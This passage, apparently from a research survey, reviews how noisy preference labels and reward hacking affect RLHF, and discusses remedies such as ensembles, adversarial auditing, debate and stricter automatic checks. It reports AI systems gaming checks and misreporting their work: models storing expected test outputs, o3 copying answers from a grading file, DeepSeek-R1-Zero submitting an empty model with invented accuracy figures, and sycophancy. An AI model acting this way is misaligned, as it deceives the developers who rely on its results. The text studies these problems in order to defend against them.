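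All three methods did worse with systematic errors than with random ones at every error rate, and Dr.DPO even fell below chance. With DPO, systematic errors in 10% of labels did more harm than random errors in 40%, though this may be partly a fluke, since DPO did slightly better with systematic errors in 20%. A method that gives less weight to labels that don't fit the general pattern will presumably do the same to correct labels once a bias has become the pattern. But such methods can help a lot against random errors. In one setting of *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), reversing 40% of labels cut DPO's win rate over the starting model from 85.4% to 69.8%, but Dr.DPO's only from 88.2% to 81.6%.

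Wu (2026) argues in *Aligning to Illusions* that the usual accuracy test fails to show the damage done by wrong labels. Wu trained two small reward models on the Anthropic data with some labels reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger. This is less serious than it sounds, because random errors shrink the differences without changing which answer scores higher, and a developer can compensate with a smaller $\beta$.

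More worryingly, Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed both reward models, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps did much less harm. Gao, Alon and Metzler had found that errors more common on close pairs were no worse than other random errors. The results probably differ because their simulated raters still got close pairs right at least half the time, whereas Wu reversed every pair in the closest 30%.

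Labeling errors in real preference data are probably not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data are noisy, and reports that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Some of that 39% must be legitimate differences of opinion. Consistent errors can be harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that "systematic calibration errors" made almost no difference to reward models trained on graded preferences, perhaps because raters who misuse a scale consistently still put most answers in the right order. The dangerous errors are consistent ones that change which answer wins, such as a preference for agreement or confidence.

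### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, so that a policy has to fool all of them. Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The error in the average of $K$ models then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share their raters' biases, so an ensemble mainly removes errors specific to individual models.

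*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were reversed. Averaging the models' scores helped only modestly. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, almost eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-N. With PPO, these methods also needed a small KL penalty.

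Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models worked better when the models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Even these ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the models sometimes made the same mistake and the policy learned to exploit it.

Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 on answers designed to fool one of the models, but only −0.05 on ordinary answers, where penalising disagreement would have added mostly noise. An ensemble is therefore better at catching strange answers than plausible ones that flatter the user.

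### New labels for the trained policy's answers

Developers often collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model acted as the rater and labelled answers to 1,000 instructions.

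The reward models became harder to exploit and the policies improved, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. A small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every method tried. Training on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. This makes training the reward model take more computation each round, but doesn't increase the labelling needed.

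The starting point for each round of policy training also affected the results. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, because they carried over the flawed behaviour they had already learned.

The simulated rater defined quality, so it could never be wrong, and new labels from it could correct any error in the smaller reward models. Human raters who like flattery, however, would reward it again in every round.

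### Training on answers that fool the reward model

Adversarial training looks for a reward model's mistakes before the policy finds them. In Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacking model to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored badly. The attacker's reward was

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

as long as the target's score $R_1$ was above its average for ordinary answers. Here $R_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is a weight greater than 1. The researchers kept the attacks on which the two models disagreed most, paired each with an ordinary answer labelled as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. This required no new human labels. After two rounds of attacks and retraining, the attacker could no longer find successful answers.

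The repaired reward models let policies train for longer before their answers got worse, but the best policy was only slightly better than before. The method used about three times as much computing power as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar. Like Bai and colleagues' check with a second reward model, Adv-RM misses any flaw that both models share.

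Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tried to catch such flaws by looking inside the reward model. They trained a "Hacker" to write answers that scored well without being detected, and an "Auditor" to tell these answers from good ones using the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor then stayed in place during ordinary PPO training, where it reduced the reward for suspicious answers:

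$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

Here $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty for doubtful answers. In one test, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with an $A$ of 0.89 would keep 79% of its reward, and one with an $A$ of 0.21 would keep 4%.

The researchers compared this with other remedies on three language models, and the table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is the share of cases in which the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Code gaming is the share of programs that exploited the visible tests, for example by storing the expected outputs.

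| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
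| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed nearly all of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness, while every other remedy reduced helpfulness by at least six points. The control in the sixth row used the same Hacker's answers without an Auditor and was less effective, so the gain didn't come only from better examples of exploits.

These results are impressive, but some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. In one test for padded answers, the Auditor misclassified 4.4% of one kind of answer and 6.8% of the other. Elsewhere, the paper reports an AUC of 0.79 on padding, which is the chance that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit. Error rates as low as those in the first test imply an AUC of at least 0.89 on the same answers, so the two tests presumably used different answers. The researchers checked the Auditor's examples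 of good answers against a trusted measure for each task. A developer would need such a measure too, and it is easier to find one for code than for personal advice.

Exploits also transferred between tasks. A Hacker trained only to game code became more sycophantic, with the rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded it for agreeing with users. Code gaming rose from 4.2% to 28.3% after training on sycophancy. Both baselines were the model before reinforcement learning, so honest training on the same tasks might also have caused some of the increase. If the transfer is real, fixing one flaw at a time is riskier than it looks, because a flaw left in one task can make a model behave worse in others.

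Detection transferred less evenly. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or padding detected the other fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between code gaming and the other two was weaker, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. An Auditor trained on sycophancy still reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets false patterns the reward model has learned and may miss faults in the preference data.

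### Helping raters judge

If raters themselves choose the wrong answer, they need better information or more help using it. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using QuALITY, the same reading test as Wen and his co-authors. The judges couldn't read the passage, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

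Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. This is encouraging because persuasive skill seems dangerous in a single model, but in a debate an honest debater can also use it to expose the other's mistakes. However, one debater always argued for the right answer, which isn't guaranteed with real questions.

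Newer studies with human judges, including the 2026 study of false trust described earlier, also support hearing both sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports that people judged disputed COVID-19 claims more accurately after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser.

A model can also point out errors in an answer before a person rates it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that such critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that others had written to be misleading. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that model critics caught more programming errors than paid reviewers did, but also reported some errors that did not exist. People working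 with a critic caught about as many errors as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

The most important test would give raters these aids and then show them answers from a policy trained to win approval. No one appears to have published such a test using the misleading programs or answers to reading questions from Wen et al.'s experiment. Khan et al. came close, but they selected persuasive arguments from many samples instead of training the debaters to persuade people.

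In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained one model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems and another to write convincing wrong ones, while a small model learned to tell them apart. As training continued, people with limited time became better at checking the first model's solutions and worse at checking the second's. Training a model to be easy to check can therefore help people check its work, but it doesn't protect them from a model trained to fool them.

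Asking raters to explain their choices is a cheaper safeguard, but it may catch few mistakes. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants objected to only 9% of these switches and often praised the text they had just turned down. This suggests that a sensible justification is weak evidence of a considered judgement. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, and annotation sites don't normally switch answers.

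### Automatic checks and AI judges

Developers can also replace raters with programs that test a model's work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models cheated on such checks. The models worked on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, analysing logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly, but the working folders contained shortcuts like those that public tests often leave open.

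In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records. It found a file meant for the grading program and copied the answers from it. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the checking program, found that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder versions |
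|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share a base model, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, mainly on automatic checks, while V3's later training relied more on example answers. The gap suggests that training on checks can teach a model to cheat them, but the two models' training also differed in other ways. Thaman tested finished models and did not measure how cheating changed during training. All 13 models are also old as of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

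A programmer can repair an automatic check more directly than anyone can correct raters' preference for confident answers. Hiding the grading files, verifying each step and making the checks stricter cut the average rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. However, Thaman expects these repairs to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

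The answers used for checking can also be wrong, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common mistakes. With up to 30% replaced, results in most settings stayed close to those from clean data, and Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% replaced. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no harmless level of wrong answers and measured worse results at 20% to 30%. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since results can be slightly but measurably worse and still count as "close" to those from clean data.

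Training without an answer key was less successful. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also tried rewarding a model for being certain, or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Training with the certainty reward eventually collapsed. With the majority reward, the reward jumped while real performance fell, much as happens when a policy over-optimises a reward model.

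AI judges can handle tasks that no program can check, but they have their own weaknesses. Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. After each had chosen an answer, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases. The human result was far worse, but the people could not see the answer they had chosen, while the models could still see their earlier reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 could not see its earlier reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

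The judges were much easier to sway with mild social pressure. When Wu wrote that the other answer was much better and asked the judge to reconsider, 13 models gave way in a median of 91.4% of cases. Nobody normally argues with a judge during training, so this doesn't measure how reliable an AI judge's ordinary scores are. But a policy might still learn to include such pressure in its answers, for example by insisting that they are correct.
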